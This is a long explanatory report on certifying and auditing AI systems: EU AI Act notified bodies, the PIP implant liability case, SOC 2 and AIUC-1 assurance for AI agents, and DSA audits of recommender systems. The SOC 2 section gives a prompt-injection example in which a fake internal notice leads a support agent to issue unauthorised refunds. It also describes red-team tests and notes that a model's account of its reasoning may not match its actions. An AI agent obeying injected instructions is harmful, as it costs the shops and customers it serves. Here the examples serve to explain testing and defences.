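Access to the model is harder to get. The notified body may ask for the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to assess conformity, has exhausted every other reasonable means, and gives its reasons. The law on trade secrets still applies. Annex VII sets no sample size, number of trials or level of assurance, so two notified bodies could do very different amounts of work before issuing the same certificate.

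These powers still go beyond those of an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier. Since the Omnibus, Annex VII's rules on quality systems, data, tests, model access and surveillance also apply to AI in Annex I products.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate identifies the provider and the system, and gives the conclusions and any conditions. It must contain enough information for others to evaluate the system and check it in use. If the system fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data were the problem, the provider has to retrain the model before applying again.

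Certification under the AI Act depends on whether the notified body can judge an AI system. The Omnibus lets bodies already designated under product law reuse documents from that designation when they apply for one under the Act. While the Omnibus was still a proposal, BSI, the British certifier, argued that such reuse should not override the Act's own requirements for notified bodies. BSI is a notified body and has an interest in keeping out weaker competitors, but its argument is reasonable, because years of assessing pacemakers do not teach a firm how to test face recognition. The Omnibus also introduced codes that tie each designation to kinds of AI, such as image processing or generative AI, so a buyer can check whether the certifier's designation covers the technology in question.

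### How long a certificate lasts, and what ends it early

Under *Article 44* (European Commission edition), a certificate lasts up to four years for a system in Annex III and up to five for one in Annex I. The notified body can renew it for the same period after a reassessment. Between assessments, the body periodically audits the quality management system and may retest the certified systems during those audits.

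If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The response must be proportionate, and the provider can appeal. Notified bodies must tell the authority that supervises them about every refusal, suspension and withdrawal, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*. A stadium that bought the system may not hear from the notified body directly, so it would be wise to have a contract that requires the seller to report any change in the certificate's status.

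A system also needs a new assessment after what the Act calls a substantial modification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a change after sale that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If the stadium company starts offering its software to shops for spotting shoplifters, it needs a new assessment because the purpose has changed.

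The Act treats systems that keep learning after sale separately, because otherwise every update might count as a modification. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Suppose the stadium company documents a monthly update with new photographs and commits to keeping false alarms below 1 in 10,000 for every age group. It could then release 48 updates during a four-year certificate without a new assessment, as long as each stays within the plan.

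The value of this exemption to the public depends on how narrow the plan is. A provider that wrote only "we will retrain the model monthly" would have determined the change but not its effect on performance, so it should not qualify. A provider that wrote a very wide performance range might qualify but face little constraint. A notified body can object to such a range when it assesses the stadium system. The hiring company, with its 1,200 retrainings a year, sets the range itself, judges whether the range is acceptable, and decides whether each retraining has stayed within it.

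A provider with a certificate must inform the notified body of any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act sets no maximum error rate. Harmonised standards are meant to turn such requirements into technical specifications. The European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. The Commission then reviews them and may publish a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal.

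Because of that reference, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (*Article 40*, as reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the system does not comply.

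An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption, however good the audit was, because the Official Journal does not list ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard for the Act. The Commission has explained that it did not simply adopt the standard because the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. Under ISO/IEC 42001 a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas the Act requires a provider to organise itself around meeting legal requirements for each high-risk system. A certified company may be able to reuse much of its paperwork, but it still has to meet the requirements that the standard does not cover.

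The Commission therefore asked for a separate standard, EN 18286, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC announced its publication at the end of July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It has had legal effect since 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

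It was the only one by then. The other standards, on subjects such as data, human oversight and accuracy, were still in development. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a new one in August 2025.

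Following EN 18286 would therefore help the stadium company show that it is properly organised, but not that its face matching is accurate. It also would not, on its own, let the company avoid a notified body. Providers can choose self-assessment only if they have applied standards or Commission specifications for the requirements on the system itself. Any biometric provider that had to comply today would therefore need a notified body unless the Commission had issued such specifications.

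Whoever writes the standards will largely decide what "accurate enough" means, and critics have objected that the drafting takes place out of public view. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards organisations work more openly, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

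### The postponed dates

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, adopted on 8 July, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. A seller who advertises a hiring tool as "AI Act compliant" in December 2026 is describing its preparations for rules that do not yet bind it.

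Older systems may be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without even a self-assessment. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

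### The PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French maker of silicone breast implants. The EU medical devices directive then in force required it to use a notified body, and it appointed TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV's auditors visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice. They did not inspect the company's business records or have any implants tested.

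In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. The government ordered a recall, and the company became insolvent. Some 300,000 women in 65 countries may have been affected, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*. TÜV Rheinland has consistently maintained that PIP deceived it with false documents.

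One of the women, Elisabeth Schmitt, received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP could no longer pay, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports her argument that TÜV could have discovered the fraud by reviewing PIP's business records, making unannounced visits and testing the product. Records such as invoices and delivery notes might have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved silicone for the implants it sold.

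Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the directive required. The EU court ruled on 16 February 2017, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (case C-219/15), that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the maker's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

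The court also held that the notified body's role is meant to protect the people who receive the devices, as Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. It left national courts to decide whether those people can claim damages from the notified body.

This rule works well against carelessness, which tends to leave traces such as complaints or inconsistent records. It is much weaker against competent fraud, because a maker who forges the right documents also removes the evidence that would oblige the notified body to look further. The counterargument is that treating every client as a suspect would make certification slower and more expensive for honest makers, and would make certifiers pay for crimes they did not commit. But the cheapest of the missing checks, comparing purchases of silicone with sales of implants, would not have required much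 suspicion.

National courts have disagreed about liability before and after the judgment. In France, the commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it. An appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015. In a second case, in January 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 claimants, or €60 million in all. France's highest civil court overturned the appeal court's 2015 decision in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

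German courts had rejected every such claim before the EU judgment. In June 2017 the Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's too, because she had not shown that TÜV had reason to be suspicious. In another PIP case in 2020, however, the same court accepted that a notified body can in principle owe damages to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court. All these results are compatible with the EU judgment, which left the conditions for liability to national law.

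### What carries over to AI

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, discuss the judgment's consequences for medical devices and for private certification in EU law generally. The most obvious parallel with the AI Act is that a product can differ from its documents even when the documents are in order. PIP's implants contained a different silicone from the one described in its file. Similarly, the stadium company could submit a model trained on photographs it had permission to use, then sell a version trained on millions of others copied from social media.

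Software can come to differ from its certified version without any fraud. Suppose false alarms are holding up the queues, and an engineer at the company adjusts the matching threshold to reduce them. The engineer makes a mistake, and the false alarm rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. In a crowd of 30,000, the system now wrongly flags about 30 people per match, up from three. If nobody updates the file, the certificate no longer describes the system the stadium is using.

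The incentives are also the same, because PIP appointed TÜV and the stadium company can apply to a notified body of its choice. Annex VII requires the notified body to run its own tests only when it is dissatisfied with the provider's. This resembles the Court's rule that a notified body must investigate when it has evidence of a problem. Convincing false results could keep either duty from arising.

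After PIP, the EU replaced its medical device directive with a stricter regulation, which requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to the maker at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. Annex VII of the AI Act requires "periodic audits" but does not require any to be unannounced. AI in a medical device therefore gets unannounced visits under the device rules, while the stadium system may never get one.

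In other respects, a notified body has an easier job with software than TÜV had with implants. Testing an implant usually destroys it, whereas a notified body can test a copy of a model file. It can also record a digital fingerprint of the approved version, a short code that changes if any character in the file changes. An inspector could then check within seconds whether the version at the stadium matches. Annex VII does not explicitly require a fingerprint, although the certificate must contain the data needed to identify the system. The check is less useful for a system that updates every month, unless the company records a new fingerprint for each version. It is also less reliable if the model runs on the company's own servers, where the company controls what the inspector sees.

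An implant is supposed to stay the same after it leaves the factory, so any change in the silicone was a warning. An AI system may legitimately change often, so the notified body has to work out which changes fall within the plan. A surgeon can find a ruptured implant, but a supporter wrongly turned away from the stadium or a job applicant wrongly ranked may never learn that the system was at fault.

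The liability rulings only partly carry over to the AI Act. The *Schmitt* judgment interprets the old medical devices directive, so a court would have to decide afresh whether notified bodies under the Act are meant to protect the people a system is used on. The Act's stated aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights suggests that they are, but a claimant would still depend on national law for damages. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring model could not bring such a claim, because the Act does not provide for a notified body to assess hiring tools. She would have to sue the seller or the employer instead.

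## A report and a certificate sold together: SOC 2 and AIUC-1

The AI Act requires no conformity assessment for most customer-service software, because answering customers' questions is not a high-risk use. Buyers have to rely on voluntary documents, and the best known of these in the software business is the SOC 2 report. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute behind SOC 2, announced that it would offer SOC 2 examinations together with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, which are programs that take actions, such as paying a refund, as well as writing text.

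A hypothetical company sells an AI support agent to online shops. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can refund up to $100 without anyone's approval. A shop considering the agent receives a SOC 2 Type 2 report for the year to 30 September 2026 and an AIUC-1 certificate issued in November.

### What is in a SOC 2 report

System and Organization Controls (SOC) is a family of reports that help companies assess the risks of outsourcing, according to AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*. SOC 1 reports cover controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, according to the Journal of Accountancy. SOC 2 reports cover the systems that process customers' data.

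The company's management writes two parts of the report. The first describes the system, including its software, staff, data and main promises to customers. It also names suppliers whose controls management has left out, which at the support company might include the developer of the underlying language model. The second is management's assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls were well designed and worked all year.

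The auditor measures the controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria, which fall into five categories.

| Category | What the controls should achieve | Example at the support company |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Keep out people who have no authorisation | Close the accounts of staff who leave |
| Availability | Keep the system running as promised | Switch to a backup when a server fails |
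| Processing integrity | Process data completely, accurately, on time and with authorisation | Send each approved refund once, to the right customer |
| Confidentiality | Protect confidential information | Hide one shop's sales figures from another |
| Privacy | Handle personal information as promised | Delete customers' addresses on schedule |

Every SOC 2 report covers the security criteria, and the company chooses whether to add the other categories. The company designs its own controls, because the criteria do not prescribe particular ones. The auditor then assesses whether those controls give reasonable assurance that the company keeps the commitments it has made to customers.

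A Type 2 report lists each control, the auditor's test and the result, including failures too small to change the auditor's opinion. Suppose the auditor checks 25 employee departures and finds that the company closed two of the employees' accounts late. The auditor might still give a clean opinion, for example because a second control had already blocked both accounts. But by the method used for the retraining reviews, two failures in 25 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 23 percent, so a careful shop would ask what the company has changed since.

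The opinion covers the description as well as the controls. The report is meant only for the company, its customers and others who know enough to understand it, and a prospective buyer usually signs a confidentiality agreement before seeing it. For the general public, companies can order a SOC 3 report, which leaves out the detailed tests and results.

A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion about a past period, and that opinion may be qualified or adverse. Many sellers advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified", but no certification body has certified them, and the AICPA does not approve them.

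### What SOC 2 can miss in an AI agent

Suppose a customer pastes a fake internal notice into the chat, with instructions to refund all her orders from the past year, and the agent issues the refunds. This is called prompt injection. Every access control in the SOC 2 report may have worked, since nobody stole a password and the payment system accepted the refunds because the agent has permission to make them.

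The agent can also do damage without an attacker. It might cancel the wrong order, or tell customers they have 60 days to return a coat when the shop allows 30. SOC 2's processing integrity category comes closest to covering such mistakes, but the company can leave it out of the audit. If the company includes it, the auditor measures accuracy against the company's own specifications, which may require fast replies without defining what counts as a correct reply.

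An auditor can add AI criteria to a SOC 2 examination and issue a SOC 2+ report. The support company might add this criterion: "The payment system rejects any refund above $100, and any refund after the fiftieth in a day for one shop." The auditor can test this like a password rule, because ordinary software outside the model enforces the limit. An agent that followed every malicious instruction could cost the shop at most $5,000 a day in refunds. A criterion for correct answers takes more work, because someone has to define a wrong answer, choose the test questions and set a tolerable error rate.

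In late October, the AICPA opened a consultation on updating its trust services criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments are open until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November, it separately proposed updating the criteria for management's description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). KPMG expects the new trust services criteria to be shorter and to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Until they take effect, how far a SOC 2 report deals with an agent's behaviour depends largely on what the company has promised about that behaviour and which controls the company has built.

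### The AIUC-1 standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, publishes AIUC-1. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to a notice from Schellman, which certified Anthropic.

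In July 2026, AIUC reproduced the standard's requirements in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. The 15 July version has 51 active requirements in six groups.

| Group | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another |
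| Security | 10 | Prevent the agent from acting beyond its authority |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs, such as high-risk advice |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls, meaning the agent's use of other software |
| Accountability | 15 | Name a person who must approve each kind of major change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

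Under each requirement, AIUC lists what a company should do and what it may do. The requirement on tool calls matters most for refunds. The company should restrict the agent to approved functions, cap its transactions and log every call. It may also require a person to approve sensitive actions, but this is optional. Some whole requirements are optional too, including the two on human oversight, which cover flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users intervene in real time. A certified agent could therefore pay refunds without a person reviewing any of them. That may be reasonable for refunds of up to $100, but a bank whose agent moves larger sums should ask which options the seller chose.

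Under the two requirements in the last group, companies must "implement or document" guardrails. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls, and advises buyers to look at the testing behind them.

### Who audits, who tests and how often

An outside auditor accredited by AIUC assesses the company's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests, then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced its full accreditation on 4 November. The British certifier BSI also audits controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

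AIUC accredits its own auditors, so "accreditation" means less here than in ISO/IEC's system, where a separate body such as ANAB vouches for the certifier. Zeltser points out that the standard rests on AIUC's authority alone.

Six requirements call for tests at least every three months, covering deliberate attacks, harmful outputs, off-topic outputs, risks specific to the customer, invented facts and tool calls. For the refund agent, AIUC suggests a test in which the tester attempts unauthorised actions, tries to reach restricted data and pushes the agent to make decisions outside its job. The evidence would include records of the agent's tool calls. AIUC advises against relying on the model's account of its reasoning, which may not match the steps it took.

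The testing requirements set no minimum number of trials and no maximum failure rate. Much of the scope depends on the company's own list of risks, which the company grades by its own tolerance. Two certified agents may therefore have undergone quite different tests.

The publicity for *AIUC-1*, an interview with one of AIUC's founders and a representative of Schellman, mentions thousands of simulated attacks. Suppose AIUC tries 3,000 times to get an unauthorised refund and always fails. The earlier formula then puts the success rate of such attempts below about 1 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. A fraudster with a script can make 1,000 attempts, though, and if the true rate is just at that limit, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent:

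$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The fraudster may also know a trick that the testers did not try. The cap on refunds limits the damage in either case, so the shop should ask for evidence of the cap as well as the test results.

Zeltser explains that the full audit takes place once a year and that AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter in between. Between tests, the seller may switch to a new language model or rewrite the agent's instructions. AIUC-1 requires the seller to define which changes need formal approval and to test those changes internally before release. One example in the standard is a change that moves the agent's test results by 10 percent. But an agent changed the day after a quarterly test could run for almost three months before an outsider tests it again. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

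### The joint offering

The AICPA and AIUC describe their partnership as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and includes the quarterly retests (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Avani Desai, who heads Schellman, a firm that provides both services, calls the offering promising but adds that better methods cannot guarantee credible results without competent and independent assessors.

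The combination makes sense because each assessment can reveal something the other would not. A SOC 2 auditor can use access records to establish who was able to change the agent's refund limit at any point over a whole year, while AIUC's testers can find out whether a customer can talk the agent into a refund.

Calling the pair "comprehensive" goes too far, because neither document certifies the company's management system for AI. Zeltser advises buyers to look for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as well. The two documents may also cover different systems. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. The support company could have a SOC 2 report on its main platform and an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent that only answers questions, but sell the shop a newer agent that pays refunds.

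The shop should also check whether the accounting firm's opinion refers to the AIUC-1 requirements. If it does not, the reasonable assurance in the SOC 2 report does not cover them. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board not to treat certification as a synonym for assurance.

### What the shop can conclude

If the SOC 2 opinion is clean and covers security, the shop can write in its purchasing file: "In the year to 30 September 2026, the company's controls over access to the system and changes to it were suitably designed and worked, in all material respects." The opinion supports this sentence with a high level of assurance, but it does not cover whether the agent gives correct answers.

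The shop can conclude from the certificate that in November 2026 AIUC decided that the named agent met the AIUC-1 requirements that applied to it, after an outside audit of its controls and technical tests. This is closer to what the shop wants to know. If the full report shows that the testers tried to obtain unauthorised refunds, the shop can add that, along with the number of attempts and successes.

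Neither the SOC 2 report nor the AIUC-1 certificate shows that the agent will give the shop's customers correct answers and pay only the refunds they are due, because the shop has its own return policy, connects the agent to its own order system and may raise the refund limit to $300. AIUC accepts this limitation. It wanted the Financial Stability Board to state that a provider's certificates do not show that a particular use is properly configured, and it lists changes to models, instructions, tools and permissions among the events that should lead to a reassessment.

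The shop can cheaply fill part of this gap by running 300 randomly chosen past customer messages through the agent, as configured for its own site, and having an experienced employee check the replies. If all 300 are correct, the error rate on messages like those is probably below about 1 percent.

### Who pays, and who loses if the standard is lax

The seller chooses and pays the auditor for both documents. Experimental evidence from another industry suggests that this arrangement can make auditors more lenient. AIUC-1 raises a further concern because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser cites the security writer Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser himself compares the arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated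 and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC may also have helped build the controls it later tests. In the process Schellman describes, AIUC's team works with the company to fix gaps, including in its policies and technical setup, and then runs the technical tests. Schellman stresses that its own role is only to assess. Desai writes that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" when it helped design the controls under review, and by that standard AIUC's role does too. ISO/IEC's rules, which do not apply to AIUC-1, bar certifiers of AI management systems from giving their clients such advice.

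AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify carefully, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. The *AIUC-1* interview similarly says the link to insurance, through the Lloyd's of London market, gives the tester "skin in the game". This is a real difference from an auditor, who collects the same fee whether or not the agent later fails. An insurer also sees claims from many companies, and could use them to tighten the standard where agents fail.

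The strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss falls on AIUC. Let *F* be what AIUC earns by certifying and insuring a weak agent, *L* the insurance claims the agent can be expected to cause, and *s* the share of those claims that AIUC bears. Refusing the agent pays only if

$$s \times L > F$$

Suppose *F* is $50,000 and *L* is $200,000. If AIUC bore all the losses, it would lose $150,000 by certifying the agent. If it bore 10 percent, it would gain $30,000, and it would break even at 25 percent. These figures are invented, and the real share depends on AIUC's agreements with the insurers behind the policies. If AIUC earned only a commission for arranging the policies, an insurer would pay the claims, but AIUC might still lose income after a bad year if the commission depended on the policies' profits. The insurer could press for a stricter standard or raise its prices.

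Insurers also count only the losses that lead to claims. A customer who gives up a valid $30 refund because the agent misinformed her will probably never claim, and neither will a seller without a policy. The founders' argument is therefore stronger for large, visible losses, such as a flood of fraudulent refunds, than for small errors that affect many people. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing how many agents fail its tests, what share of losses it bears and how often certified agents lead to claims.

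AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance, and it warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". That risk applies to AIUC's own tests, since an attack the tests don't cover could work against every agent that passed them.

The market for SOC 2 reports has its own incentive problem. Zeltser writes that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened the credibility of SOC. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the market's problems to the mistakes that destroyed Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint has an interest in this market, and its press release is weak evidence of how many reports are bad.

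A shop can look for warning signs in the report it receives, such as a description so general that it would fit any software company. The auditor may also have tested most controls only by asking staff about them, or tested none of the controls over refunds. The shop can check that the firm that signed the opinion is a licensed accounting firm, and ask for the results of the firm's latest peer review, in which other accountants examine its work.

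## Audits of platform algorithms under the EU Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, requires the largest online platforms in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year and publish the report, without its confidential passages. The platform pays for the audit, as Google (2025) notes in its published response to one. A SOC 2 report, by contrast, is voluntary, and a customer can read it only if the supplier agrees to show it.

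The audit duty applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Designated services include Facebook, TikTok, X, Google Search and Booking.com. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). A service's first audited period starts four months after its designation, so ChatGPT's first report should be ready by about December 2027.

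These audits are the largest trial so far of reasonable assurance for algorithms. Each covers dozens of obligations, several of which concern recommender systems, the software that selects which posts, videos or products each user sees. Nineteen services published reports in the first round and 23 in the second.

### The rules for the audits

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets rules for how auditors work and requires them to reach reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level, on every obligation.

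The auditor first estimates the audit risk for each obligation. The regulation divides this into inherent, control and detection risk, as accountants do, but defines inherent risk as the risk that a service will break a rule because of what it is and who uses it. A video app popular with 13-year-olds, for example, has a high inherent risk of breaking the rule on protecting minors.

The auditor must always test the provider's internal controls and analyse information about its compliance, including information about its algorithms. Direct tests of compliance, such as giving an algorithm inputs and recording its outputs, are compulsory only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. The regulation's recitals, which explain the rules but do not create duties of their own, go further by stating that methods for auditing algorithms should include tests. They mention simulated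 environments, data collected from the live service and deliberate attempts to make a system fail.

Samples must be representative, and the report must justify their size. The auditor must account for personalisation and for changes to the service during the year. An auditor who sampled only the feeds of adults in Germany, for example, would learn little about what teenagers in Romania see.

The provider plays a large part in setting the audit criteria. Before the audit starts, it gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor must define the criteria "on the basis of" that information.

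For each obligation, the auditor then gives one of three conclusions:

| Conclusion | What the auditor concludes with reasonable assurance |
|---|---|
| Positive | The provider complied |
| Positive with comments | The provider complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not change the result |
| Negative | The provider did not comply |

An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why. The report also contains an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. A platform that fails one of 80 obligations therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that fails all 80, so the separate conclusions are much more informative.

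### The results, round by round

The first audit reports came out at the end of 2024. Three big accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Among the social media platforms, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting, which is not one of the big accounting firms. In the second round, a year later, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

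KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds of audits. KPMG's Dutch branch produced the study, which includes audits by KPMG itself.

| | Published late 2024 | Published late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |

The percentages in each column add up to 100 without including obligations on which the auditor declined to give an opinion, so the study appears to leave those out. A platform's figures could therefore improve if its auditor stopped giving an opinion on a difficult obligation.

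Every first-round audit report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In the second round, 19 services received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating them on so many points. Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions of any service in the second round, after having none in the first.

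The second-round results differ greatly by obligation, as KPMG's figures show:

| Obligation | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let users choose between recommender options (Article 27(3)) | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a feed that does not rely on profiling (Article 38) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
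| Reduce those risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Notify people promptly of decisions on content they reported, and of how to appeal (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors failed platforms most often on notifications, where they can sample messages and check when each one went out and whether it mentioned an appeal. They failed no platform on recommender systems, although 13 to 25 percent of conclusions on those duties had been negative in the first round. Some platforms had improved, for instance by publishing better descriptions of their systems, but a platform can also pass more easily when nobody has defined what counts as failure.

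The third round is under way. Some services had yet to publish by 1 December 2026 (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*), and there were no totals. FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument.

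### What auditors tested on recommender systems

A platform that offers several recommender options, such as "most relevant" and "newest first", must let users switch between them at any time. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how EY and KPMG audited this duty in the first round.

| Service and auditor | What the auditor reported | The question behind it |
|---|---|---|
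| YouTube, EY | Recommendations before and after a change of options showed that the user's choice had an influence | Does the setting do anything? |
| Facebook and Instagram, EY | Users could find the setting easily and change it at any time | Does the setting exist? |
| TikTok, KPMG | The evidence was not sufficient to assess every change TikTok had made to its recommenders | Did the setting work for the whole period? |

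YouTube, Facebook and Instagram received positive assessments. According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, acknowledged limits of this kind. KPMG had also set itself the hardest question. Under the regulation, a negative conclusion is only for a provider that has not complied, so an auditor who lacks evidence should give no conclusion and explain why.

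The auditor's choice of question matters because platforms change their recommenders all the time. Suppose an update breaks the setting on one day in ten. An auditor who asks only whether the setting exists will never find the fault, and one who tries it on a single random day will miss the fault 90 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, the auditor has to test on 29 random days, since 0.9<sup>29</sup> is just under 0.05.

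EY's auditors inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender and found that its main parameters matched those YouTube describes to the public, according to a passage quoted by Holznagel. This is useful evidence that the description is accurate, but code reveals little about how a recommender affects a particular user, because that also depends on the data the system has learned from.

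Elsewhere in the same report, EY stated that it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may repeat their programmers' biases. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. Holznagel calls this a white flag and argues that suspecting that an algorithm may not work properly is a reason to test it. A positive conclusion on Article 27 covers the information and choices that the platform gives its users, and is not an opinion on the recommender itself.

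### Whose benchmarks?

The DSA uses many terms that someone must define before an auditor can check compliance with them, such as "timely", "frequently" and "reasonable certainty". In its Facebook audit, EY used the text of the law as its criteria and added Meta's definitions where Meta had supplied them. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give legal interpretations. Holznagel found no instance in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

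The report does make those definitions public. For complaints, Meta defines "without undue delay" as within 72 hours. It considers a user to be "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and the penalty then starts with a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel finds that surprisingly lenient.

The ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling applies only when the platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18, so an audit's result depends on how that phrase is defined. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors took it to mean the age the user had stated. If 200 of a platform's 1,000 child users claim to be adults, the platform can meet this benchmark by showing no profiled advertisements to the other 800, while the 200 may still receive them. For YouTube, EY reported having validated "with reasonable accuracy" that the service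 distinguishes minors from adults, but according to Solarova and colleagues, EY gave neither a method nor an accuracy figure. The audits therefore reached similar-looking conclusions from different evidence, using self-declared ages for Facebook and Instagram and a classifier with an unknown error rate for YouTube.

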